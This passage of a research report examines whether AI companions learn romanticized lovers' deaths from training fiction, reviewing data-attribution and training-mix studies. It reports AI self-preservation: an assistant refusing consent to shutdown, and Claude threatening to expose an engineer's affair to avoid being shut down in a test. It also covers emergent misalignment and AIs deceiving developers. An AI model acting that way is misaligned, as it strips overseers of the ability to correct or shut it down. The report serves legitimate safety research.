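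| Neutral lovers | Tragic lovers | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations amount to 90 per chatbot, far too few to tell whether a behavior occurs 1% or 2% of the time. Transluce's 50,000 conversations average about 650 per model variant. If a behavior never appeared in 650 conversations, its true rate could still be nearly 0.5%. Low rates matter when a product has many users. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT, and 0.5% of them would be 6,000 people a week. That isn't a forecast, because real users differ from simulated ones.

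The experiment is feasible, since 4,600 conversations is less than a tenth of what Transluce ran. With 50 pairs, each lover would have 46 conversations. The formula treats all conversations as independent, but those with the same lover will tend to resemble each other. If the effect of the setting varies a lot between pairs, 2,300 conversations per group won't be enough, and writing more pairs will help more than running more conversations with the existing ones.

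The judge's mistakes would also matter more than usual because the trope is rare. Suppose the judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. The measured rates would then be about 2% and 3% instead of 1% and 2%, so a doubling would look like a 50% increase. Roughly 45 of the 115 or so flagged conversations would be false alarms. Trained coders could read all the flagged conversations within a few days, along with a sample of the unflagged ones to check for cases the judge missed.

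## Tracing an output back to the stories in the training text

If the tragic lovers in that experiment promised reunion after death more often than the others, researchers would still have to find out where the model learned to do this. They could check which stories the training text contains. They could also use data attribution, a family of methods for estimating which training texts contributed to a given output. No study found so far has traced a romantic line about death in this way, but researchers have traced villainous personas, bad advice and an AI's pleas not to be shut down.

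### Fiction in open training collections

A few large training collections are open to anyone. One of them, Dolma, holds 3 trillion tokens of web pages, news, books, Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles. Its sources include Project Gutenberg, a free library that has *Romeo and Juliet*, *Wuthering Heights* and *A Tale of Two Cities*. So Dolma almost certainly contains the classic versions of tragic romance, reunion after death and sacrifice for the beloved.

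In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) made the first detailed survey of storytelling in Dolma, a pretraining dataset. They rated about 400 passages by hand for features such as conflict, emotion and how much the passage shows events from a character's perspective. A language model rated 25,000 passages, and smaller models trained on its ratings then scored about 13 million. Reddit and Gutenberg scored high on conflict and on characters' perspectives, while Wikipedia scored low on both. Creative writing was about as varied as the whole sample, so a developer who cut back on fiction to reduce tragedy would lose many other kinds of story too.

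None of these features is a trope. Each passage was only three sentences long, which is enough to show a woman weeping at her lover's grave but not whether she decides to kill herself to join him. Johnson and colleagues also favored passages that looked like stories, so their sample can't show what share of Dolma is narrative.

*Organize the Web* (2025) found that creative writing made up 1.9% of its corpus, which gives a rough estimate for the web. At that share, a collection the size of Dolma would hold 57 billion tokens of it, or about 400,000 novels' worth. But developers rarely train on the raw web. A mixture tuned for a popular exam-style benchmark cut creative writing to 0.4%, whereas one common quality filter raised it to 5.4%. Choices unrelated to fiction can therefore change the share of fiction in a model's training text more than thirteenfold.

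Much of the romanticized self-destruction in the training text probably comes from fan fiction. *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (2022) reported that one nonprofit site, Archive of Our Own, held more than 9.7 million works. Users also ask chatbots for fan fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified about half of the fiction requests in a set of real chatbot conversations as fan fiction, and over a quarter as sexually explicit.

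The archive may also offer the easiest way to count tropes, because its authors label their own stories. *Trigger Warnings* (2022), which used about 8 million of the archive's works as source material, explains that authors can choose from four standard warnings, including one for the death of a major character, and add further tags. That warning covers a stabbing as well as a suicide pact, and authors may decline to use it, so a count would have to rely on the more specific tags.

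No study found so far has counted the five tropes in any training collection. The closest is *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which measured harmful material in three web collections, including a category for self-inflicted harm. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation accounted for 91% of the labeled cases in that category. The paper counts harmful pages, and a classifier might not flag a page that presents death as a lovers' reunion.

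Researchers could adapt the method used on Dolma by using longer passages and asking about tropes, but the tropes' rarity would be a problem. If one passage in 100,000 contains a romanticized death, 13 million passages would contain about 130. A random sample of 25,000 would most likely contain none, so there would be no examples to train a classifier on. Tagged fan fiction could supply them.

A count would show only that the model had the chance to learn the trope. Roland and So have a small example suggesting that a model may have learned it. When their novel-trained version of BERT generated fifty sentences from scratch, one included the words "when i die, you will be my wife". They also found that novels helped the model most with passages at turning points in a story, and nearly all of those passages included at least one man and one woman. But one sentence in fifty proves nothing about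 tragic romance, and reading it doesn't reveal which of the novels it came from.

### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out whether a text contributed to an output is to remove the text, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Doing this for every text in a large collection is infeasible. Influence functions estimate the change from the finished model.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The calculation needs three things, all of which describe what happens when those numbers change slightly:

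- The output's gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the output becomes more probable (strictly, the rate at which the logarithm of its probability rises) as that parameter increases.
- The text's gradient is the same kind of list for a training text. It gives the direction in which training on that text pulls the parameters.
- The curvature matrix, or Hessian, describes how quickly the model's predictions of the whole training collection get worse as the parameters move away from their trained values.

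The estimated influence is their product, with the curvature matrix inverted:

influence = (output's gradient)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (text's gradient)

Here H is the curvature matrix, and the raised T means that the first list is written as a row so that the multiplication yields a single number. The formula follows from a balance of forces. If someone gives a text slightly more weight in training, it pulls the parameters its way, while the rest of the collection pulls them back. The parameters settle where the two pulls are equal, at a distance proportional to H⁻¹ times the text's gradient. Multiplying by the output's gradient converts that movement into a change in the output. (Many papers put a minus sign in front because they use the gradient of the model's error, which points the opposite way.)

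Suppose a model has two parameters and its curvature matrix is diag(2, 0.5). The curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, and the parameters don't interact. The inverse is diag(0.5, 2). The output's gradient is (1, 1), so raising either parameter makes the output more likely. Text A has the gradient (2, 0) and text B has the gradient (0, 1).

| Calculation | Text A | Text B |
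|---|---|---|
| Plain product of the two gradients | 1×2 + 1×0 = 2 | 1×0 + 1×1 = 1 |
| Influence | 1×0.5×2 + 1×2×0 = 1 | 1×0.5×0 + 1×2×1 = 2 |
| Influence with 1 added to each curvature | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 |

A has the larger gradient and the higher plain product. But its gradient acts on a parameter that the rest of the collection tightly constrains, so training on A hardly changes that parameter. B acts on a loosely constrained parameter and has twice as much influence as A. A text with the gradient (0, −1) would score −2, which means that training on it makes the output less likely.

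The last row shows that the ranking can depend on technical choices. In a large model some curvatures are close to zero, and dividing by them would produce extremely large scores, so researchers add a constant, called damping, to all of them. In this example a damping of 1 produces a tie, and any higher value ranks A first again.

Large models make the calculation much harder. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many for any computer to store. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as treating each layer separately. The result also describes a small change to the finished model, so it can miss effects that build up over a training run, such as when an early text alters what the model learns from everything after it.

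### An AI that asked to stay on

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this to large language models. The models it studied are now old, but it covered role-play, and no later attribution study found so far addresses characters and plots more directly.

A user told an early Anthropic assistant that its experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse and colleagues searched for the training texts that most influenced that reply. For a 52-billion-parameter model, these were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things. The most influential text was a scene in which the spaceship computer Hal, apparently lonely, asks its departing crew why they are leaving. The second was a story about a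 man close to death in a desert, watching a snake. That story has no AI, but it shares the theme of wanting to go on living.

A model with 810 million parameters gave quite different results. Its most influential training texts included a history of American bishops and an article on Israeli politics, which shared little with the conversation except words such as "continue" and "existing". If this pattern holds for love stories, a small model might connect Adrian's invitation with any page that mentions crossing over, and only a larger model might connect it with *Wuthering Heights*.

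The researchers found no near-copies of the assistant's words in the training text. They concluded that the model was imitating behavior at an abstract level, and that this explained the role-play better than any hidden ability to plan. The influence was also spread over many texts. If models learn in a similar way how romantic characters talk about death, we shouldn't expect to trace an output to a single novel.

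When the assistant played an AI that would do anything to make paperclips, the most influential training texts were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. A model can evidently learn how a kind of character behaves from descriptions as well as from stories. Encyclopedia summaries of *Tristan und Isolde* or essays attacking *Werther* might therefore teach the trope even if a developer removed the works themselves from the training data.

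Order also mattered, since a text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. In one example, a text that alternated English sentences with their Chinese translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Chinese translation. Reversing each pair reduced its influence to 0.030. A novel that opens with two bodies in a tomb and then goes back to the courtship might contribute less to a conversation that moves from love to death than one told in order. This is speculation, and Grosse and colleagues caution that complete training might overcome the limit.

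The researchers searched only a fraction of the training text and calculated influence on the pretrained model, although the assistant's replies came from a model that had been trained further. They also never retrained the model without the science fiction. Their evidence links the reply to stories about machines reluctant to be shut down, but it doesn't show that the assistant would have agreed to the shutdown without those stories.

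### Where villainous personas come from

A single reply may be a poor guide to a character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) instead investigates where the persona features behind emergent misalignment come from. The study has four stages, and the last shows how attribution can mislead.

To create misaligned models, the researchers first trained four open models, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They trained comparison models on good advice about the same subjects. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, while the comparison models almost never did.

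Then they looked for differences inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into many thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Bad advice had strengthened features related to manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and requests for an "uncensored" AI. It had weakened features related to refusal, empathy, the assistant's identity and responding to a crisis. (A weaker crisis response is just what one wouldn't want in Adrian, although nobody tested these models on suicidal users.)

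A difference might be a side effect, so the researchers tested whether the features caused the behavior. They used steering, which adds a feature's direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. Steering with about a fifth of the 126 selected features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest feature, which responds to requests for an evil or uncensored persona, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, far more often than the bad advice had. Features picked at random had almost no effect. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in some misaligned models, which makes it a possible remedy as well.

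Persona features affect what these models write, as they do in GPT-4o. One of the features that caused misalignment in the largest model responds to infidelity and jealousy, the topics closest to romance in the study.

To find out where these features came from, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated 23 of the features. Recurring narratives appeared near the top: dark and manipulative villains, domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and vigilantes who describe harm as self-defense. Many of the documents were blogs and opinion pieces, and others were fan pages about fictional characters. The features for sarcasm responded to mockery of almost anything.

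A story about a villain can activate a feature in a model without having helped to create that feature, so the activation doesn't show that such stories create villainous models. The companies behind these four models also haven't published their training text, so outsiders don't know whether the documents were in it.

Vetter and colleagues therefore trained models on the documents they had found. An AI first removed web clutter and wrote a question for each document to answer, but kept the human author's content and tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time. The researchers then had an AI write new questions and answers, using each document only for its subject matter. Models trained on 1,000 of these pairs gave misaligned answers up to about 11% of the time and mostly stayed coherent.

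Part of that effect came from the format, since question-and-answer pairs based on random web pages also caused some misalignment. In the largest model, the rate was 4% for those pairs and 10% for the pairs based on villains. The villains therefore contributed to the effect, but only after an AI had turned them into answers. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the question-and-answer form made the difference or whether models learn more easily from AI-written prose. They suggest that the model had already learned the persona in pretraining and that the pairs linked it to the assistant.

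If romantic characters work the same way, a developer who adds a thousand Victorian love stories late in training may see no change in its companions, while a thousand AI-written chats based on those stories could have a real effect. The result doesn't rule out an effect from the stories in pretraining. The models trained on human text often became incoherent before they showed any consistent character, so this was a weak test of what the documents can teach. In *Story Imprinting*, stories did change how GPT-4.1 answered rude users, but those stories repeated one clear pattern, and the web documents did not.

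### Looking for a concept instead of a sentence

When researchers use influence functions to trace a single output back to training texts, the texts that score highest often share the output's words rather than its meaning. This weakness matters a great deal for fiction. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a misaligned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this output to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

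Their method, published in February 2026, replaces the output's gradient with the gradient of a concept. They first find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then estimate which training texts would increase activity in that direction. For the revenge answer, the method identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

They tested the rankings by retraining on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful material such as bad medical advice or arithmetic mistakes. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the trait substantially, and on all four datasets, rankings from concept influence reduced it more than those from ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them.

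They also tried a shortcut that ranks texts by how strongly they activate the concept, without using gradients. The shortcut took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. At those speeds, a million texts would take about 16 hours with the shortcut and nearly two weeks with the full method. Vetter and colleagues later used much the same shortcut to rank their web documents.

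The shortcut worked well when the training examples resembled the behavior, as bad medical advice resembles other bad advice. It sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes, which look nothing like evil behavior. Similarly, a search for texts that resemble a lovers' suicide could miss science fiction about uploaded minds, one possible source of what Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas.

### Which bad advice matters most

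In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked a finer question: when every example in a training set is harmful, do some do more damage than others? (Both lead researchers had also worked on *Concept Influence*, so the two studies are not wholly independent.)

Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, 45% of its answers to a range of other questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The researchers trained 12 models for each comparison, changing the random starting values and the order of the examples, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

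Researchers calculated influence by comparing better and worse answers to the same question, rather than using misaligned answers alone. They gave the better and worse answers opposite signs, so that whatever the answers had in common, such as being in English, canceled out. The same method would be useful for fiction.

A safety classifier scores how harmful a text looks. In a set that mixed good and bad advice, it told the two apart almost perfectly, far better than the influence scores did. Yet removing examples by influence score changed the model's behavior more than removing them by classifier score, so the texts that look most harmful aren't necessarily the ones that change the model most.

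Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples had more influence. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but sorting by those qualities didn't work as well as sorting by influence. On some sets of advice, the rankings from two different models were negatively correlated, whereas rankings from repeated runs of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A list of the most influential love stories for an open model might therefore be of little use to Character.AI.

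The effects are also modest. Removing a fifth of a small, uniformly harmful training set produced an improvement of five percentage points. A trope spread thinly across billions of web pages would probably be harder to remove.

### When reinforcement learning is the teacher

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies and a reward makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If an AI companion learned to promise eternal reunion because users kept replying to such promises, the texts responsible would be its own earlier replies, which attribution might not find.

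In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), Nautiyal tested this in October by planting a behavior with a known cause. He rewarded a small model for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", and then checked whether attribution could find the replies that had earned the reward. The standard methods seemed to work at first, doing over four times better than chance.

But so did a control that ignored the behavior and ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients. It matched or beat the best real method in two of three runs. The methods had identified steps at which the model was learning something, but not which replies within those steps were responsible. When Nautiyal examined individual replies, a reply's fluency predicted the behavior about as well as any gradient did. After he corrected for fluency, the result changed from run to run, and even when the same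 model generated a new batch of replies.

Retraining gave much clearer evidence of the cause than the gradient methods, which couldn't reliably find it. In a closely related earlier setup, leaving out the rewarded replies reduced the share of test prompts that triggered the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of other replies had no effect.

This is one researcher's work on one small model and a nonsense word, and a larger model might behave differently. A nonsense word should also be easier to trace than a tone of tender fatalism. One encouraging result was that the gradient for the planted word alone, taken from places where the model had used it, pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs. It did not when the word was placed artificially at the start of a reply. Anyone tracing a line of dialogue should therefore start from the few words that matter,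 in the conversation where the model used them.

### Tracing a promise of reunion

Suppose a lover from the matched-character experiment tells a cheerful user that he will wait for her beyond the grave, where nobody will part them. To trace this promise to the training text, researchers should use a model whose pretraining and post-training texts are both public, such as OLMo 3, because the source could be a small set of post-training stories. They would collect a few hundred such promises from different characters so that the results don't depend on the wording of one.

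Researchers could first check whether the model is copying. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a searchable index of about 600 billion tokens that includes self-published novels, Reddit and web pages. A word-for-word match would be evidence of copying, but the lack of one would be little evidence against the stories' influence, since the science fiction behind the shutdown reply didn't match it word for word either.

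Next they need a control output. In the same conversation, the lover could say that he will wait for her at his country house, and that nobody will part them there. This line has the same tenderness, vocabulary and rhythm, but no death. Subtracting its gradient from the original line's gradient removes much of what the two lines share.

The two-parameter example shows why this helps. Suppose the first parameter affects how romantic the prose is and the second affects whether love ends in death. The promise beyond the grave has the gradient (1, 1), as before, and the promise of a country house has (1, 0). Text A has an influence of 1 on both lines, so its difference is 0. Text B has an influence of 2 on the grave line and 0 on the country house line, so its difference is 2. Without the control, a developer might have deleted both texts, even though A taught the model only the romantic style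 and B is the one that taught it to end love in death.

The search should cover obituaries, hymns, condolence messages and song lyrics as well as novels. Obituaries often say that a widow has been reunited with her husband, and the other three express similar ideas. The people who write them usually aren't thinking of suicide. If these other texts had the most influence, filtering out tragic romance would leave the main source in place, and few developers would want to remove all obituaries from the training text.

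The ranking then has to do better than simpler methods, such as searching for shared words or ranking texts by the size of their gradients. In Nautiyal's experiment, ranking by gradient size matched the influence methods. If either simpler method finds the same texts, the influence scores have added no information about where the output about dying for love came from.

Even a ranking that passes these tests shows only which texts the model treats as related to the promise. To find out whether they caused it, researchers have to train again without them. They would need at least four versions of the model:

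- one trained on everything
- one without the highest-ranked texts
- one without the same amount of randomly chosen text
- one without the same amount of tragic romance that ranked low

If only the second version makes fewer promises of reunion in death, and it promises country houses as often as before, the highest-ranked texts very probably helped cause the behavior. If the fourth version improves just as much, removing tragic romance in general works and the ranking was unnecessary. The test should use different characters from those used to build the ranking. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would again take at least 2,300 conversations per version, and more if models trained the same way differ much from each other.

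Finding no change would be harder to interpret. If 10,000 texts contain the same trope, removing 100 of them may have no visible effect, even though each contributed a little. Researchers should therefore remove larger and larger shares of these texts and see whether the rate eventually falls.

The main obstacle is compute. With 12 runs per version, as Paulo and colleagues used, the test requires 48 trained models. That is manageable for a short final stage of training or for very small models, but not for the full pretraining of a large one. Small models, however, may learn little more about a promise of reunion than its vocabulary, so models small enough to retrain 48 times may not learn from plots. It would take less compute to skip the ranking, choose the stories in advance, and train a handful of models with and without them.

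## Training experiments that change the stories a model learns from

Researchers have trained matching models with and without stories about AI. The internet is full of stories and articles about AIs that lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off. A model trained on that text may come to expect such behavior from an AI, and then behave that way itself when told that it is one. The hypothesis about Adrian is the same, except that the stories are about doomed lovers.

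### Four training mixes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All four trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, but the mixes differed in their material about AI:

- The first mix was ordinary text, with the usual amount of discussion of AI.
- For the second, the researchers removed most of that discussion with a blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the documents. They repeated other documents to keep the total the same.
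- The third was ordinary text plus about 1% of AI-written documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice and makes the wrong one.
- The fourth was ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which the AI makes the right choice.

The added documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

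| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(In the last column, an instruction told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions. This is direct evidence that text about a kind of character affects how a model plays that character. It is weaker evidence about fiction, because the blocklist removed news and research as well as stories about evil robots.

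Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. One possible reason is that a model trained on almost no text about AI has seen few examples of how an AI should act when it could misbehave without consequences. On a personality test, the model trained on filtered data gave answers closer to random guessing, which gave it higher scores than the ordinary model for traits such as psychopathy. The added examples, by contrast, often show an AI considering the wrong action and deciding against it. The equivalent for tragic romance would be a story like Papageno's, in which someone is tempted by death and chooses to live, since a cheerful love story in which nobody considers dying wouldn't teach the same thing.

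### The bad-AI model that improved

All four models had the same post-training, which included about two million example conversations and a stage in which they learned to prefer better replies to worse ones. The model with the extra bad-AI documents had been the worst of the four before it, but surprisingly ended up better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. On the held-out questions, it chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 31% for the ordinary model.

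Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behavior may make the behavior easier to remove in post-training. If tragic romances have the same effect, filtering them out could make the finished companion worse. But most of the safety examples in post-training concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AIs that deceive their developers, so it isn't obvious how they could have corrected this fault. The model had also begun to improve before post-training, while the share of documents about badly behaved AIs in its training text stayed constant, and the researchers couldn't explain that either.

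The reversal disappeared when the researchers added the bad-AI documents late. When they added them only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the training before post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time before post-training and 42% afterwards. When they added them only in the final 1 billion tokens, the rates were 74% and 43%. So the documents apparently did more lasting harm when the model saw them shortly before post-training. A developer who adds romantic fiction late in a companion model's training therefore has more reason to worry about that fiction than about the romantic novels in the original web text.

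Good-AI documents also worked when the researchers added them late in training, so a company can use them without starting over. Capability fell modestly on average. Across seven standard tests, none of which measured fiction, the ordinary model averaged 49%, the model with good-AI documents throughout training averaged 45%, and those with late additions averaged 47%. The drop was larger on some tests, including one of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66% to 55%.

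### How far the result extends

These are multiple-choice questions, and answering them is very different from writing a lover's lines. The effect on character also seems to have been narrow, since the good-AI documents hardly changed the models' scores for broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per mix, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Other training can also produce a similar result. OLMo 2, a public model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same instruction, without the added documents.

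In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added only fiction during midtraining, and it worked poorly. One set of stories put kind, reliable AIs into old novels, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion. This set had 881 million tokens, considerably more than the main good-AI documents used at that stage, but it reduced misaligned choices much less. The researchers suspect that too much of the fiction is scenery and plot, or that a small model can't apply the lesson of a gentle adventure to a high-stakes decision. The main documents were also much more similar to the test questions.

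In the other set, the virtuous character was an invented entity that the stories identified with a special marker rather than as an AI. When the researchers told the model to act as that entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The result is small, but it is relevant to role-play because the character wasn't the default assistant. A model can evidently learn from stories how a specific character behaves and use that when asked for the character by name.

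In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of good-AI documents, another on the same amount of bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study.

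In ordinary chat, the good-AI and bad-AI models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of document. When the models carried out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of AI misbehavior more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. If the same is true of love stories, a story's subject could matter more than its ending, and a filter that removed *Romeo and Juliet* but kept happier stories about suicidal lovers might have unexpected effects.

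### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

The best-known claim that a model learned bad behavior from stories concerns Anthropic's Claude. In the test behind the claim, an AI with access to a fictional company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account for the public, reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs.

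*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behavior to the pretraining prior. Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. The researchers argue that in this unfamiliar situation, Claude treated the prompt, which involved a threatened AI and a compromising secret, as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would.

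The first piece of evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name than when it called the AI Claude, though the rate was still fairly high under the name Claude. Apparently its own name kept the model closer to the character that safety training had shaped. Companion characters almost never have the underlying model's name, so Adrian may also be more likely to misbehave.

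The researchers then trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After the same short course of chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had skipped the stories. Training on a much larger collection of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude, models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

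Some of the stories dealt with psychological health. Their characters set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect. If the inner monologue is what helps, a story used to train an AI companion should show a lover's reasons for refusing to call death a reunion, as well as the refusal.

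These experiments support the claim that stories can change how a model behaves in a situation they never mention. They don't show where the blackmail came from, because nobody removed science fiction from Claude's pretraining and ran the test again. The technical account says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports a stronger public claim, that Anthropic thinks the behavior came primarily from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

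Training that reduces misbehavior doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people about ethical dilemmas, which reduced the average rate of misbehavior in their tests from 22% to about 1%. This doesn't mean that a lack of such conversations had caused Claude to blackmail engineers. The story experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction, so its results can't separate the effect of admirable AIs from that of extra reading in general.

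The researchers tested a rival explanation, that Anthropic's own post-training had rewarded the behavior. Misbehavior declined during further reinforcement learning, which counts against this. But that training was aimed at harmlessness, so the result can't rule out a contribution from other kinds of training, such as training to complete coding tasks. The study of four training mixes provides some of the missing evidence, because its researchers removed text about AI and misaligned choices became less common. Together, the two studies make it likely that text about AIs contributed to the blackmail, but how much of that contribution came from fiction is still a guess.

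Whatever the cause, the remedies worked on this test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it.

### Small batches with unexpected effects

A much smaller amount of text can also change a model's character if it comes late in training. In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions and 6% of the time to a broader set of 48. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts these figures and notes that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned from the implied motive for writing the code.

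The paper's experiments suggest that the model learned the bad character during pretraining. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, training on four unrelated kinds of bad example seemed to use the same small group of persona features, which existed before any of that training. Blocking these features during training reduced misaligned answers from 28% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been trained on bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. If models have a similar feature for the doomed lover, a little training after pretraining could strengthen it, even if the training text never mentioned suicide.

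Models trained on bad examples don't always describe themselves in a way that matches their behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad example. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as well-behaved AIs. So a developer can't rely on asking a companion model whether it romanticizes death.

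A model trained on nineteenth-century bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, which researchers call weird generalization. Similarly, if a company trained a companion chatbot on Victorian love letters to improve its prose, the chatbot might also pick up Victorian ideas about dying for love. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

How far such a trait spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models in one subject area and measured how often the new trait appeared there and elsewhere. After a standard mathematical rescaling, the two rates lay close to a straight line, which was the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Gentler training reduced the spread mainly because the models learned the trait less well. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers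 reduced the spread and kept most of the intended learning.

People are much worse at predicting which texts will have side effects. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues published 6,575 small datasets that induce behavior with little apparent connection to their contents (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). The datasets cover eight behaviors, including giving self-harm advice, acting distressed and talking like someone from the nineteenth century. A model trained on one dataset of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

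The researchers chose the datasets for their effect on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them produced the same side effect in all five of the other models tested. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and tried to choose each dataset's side effect from a list of eight behaviors. In 63% of cases, they picked a behavior that the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets induce more than one of the behaviors. An AI model scored 86%.

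A person checking a romance collection line by line, or a filter that looks for lovers' deaths, could evidently approve a text that makes a companion less safe. But Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for these datasets, so their collection doesn't show how often ordinary romance has such effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on the same data.

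### Can the findings apply to tragic lovers?

Almost everything so far concerns an AI playing an AI. Adrian is a dead human being, and the user asked for him.

One reason to expect the findings to carry over to role-play is that a model can fall back on its pretraining prior for any character, not just an AI. Anthropic's post-training had a gap around AIs with access to email, and the gap is surely larger for romantic ghosts. Training a model for role-play can also weaken its existing safety training. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) trained 95 models, each to play a different character, and their average score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 98 to 75. The risk varied with the character's traits.

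Human characters can influence a model too. In one *Story Imprinting* experiment, the stories featured human helpers who started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. When the assistant was tested in ordinary conversation, traits had passed from the human helpers to the AI that resembled them. A lover in a novel resembles a lover in role-play far more closely than a human helper resembles a chatbot, so traits should transfer more easily in role-play.

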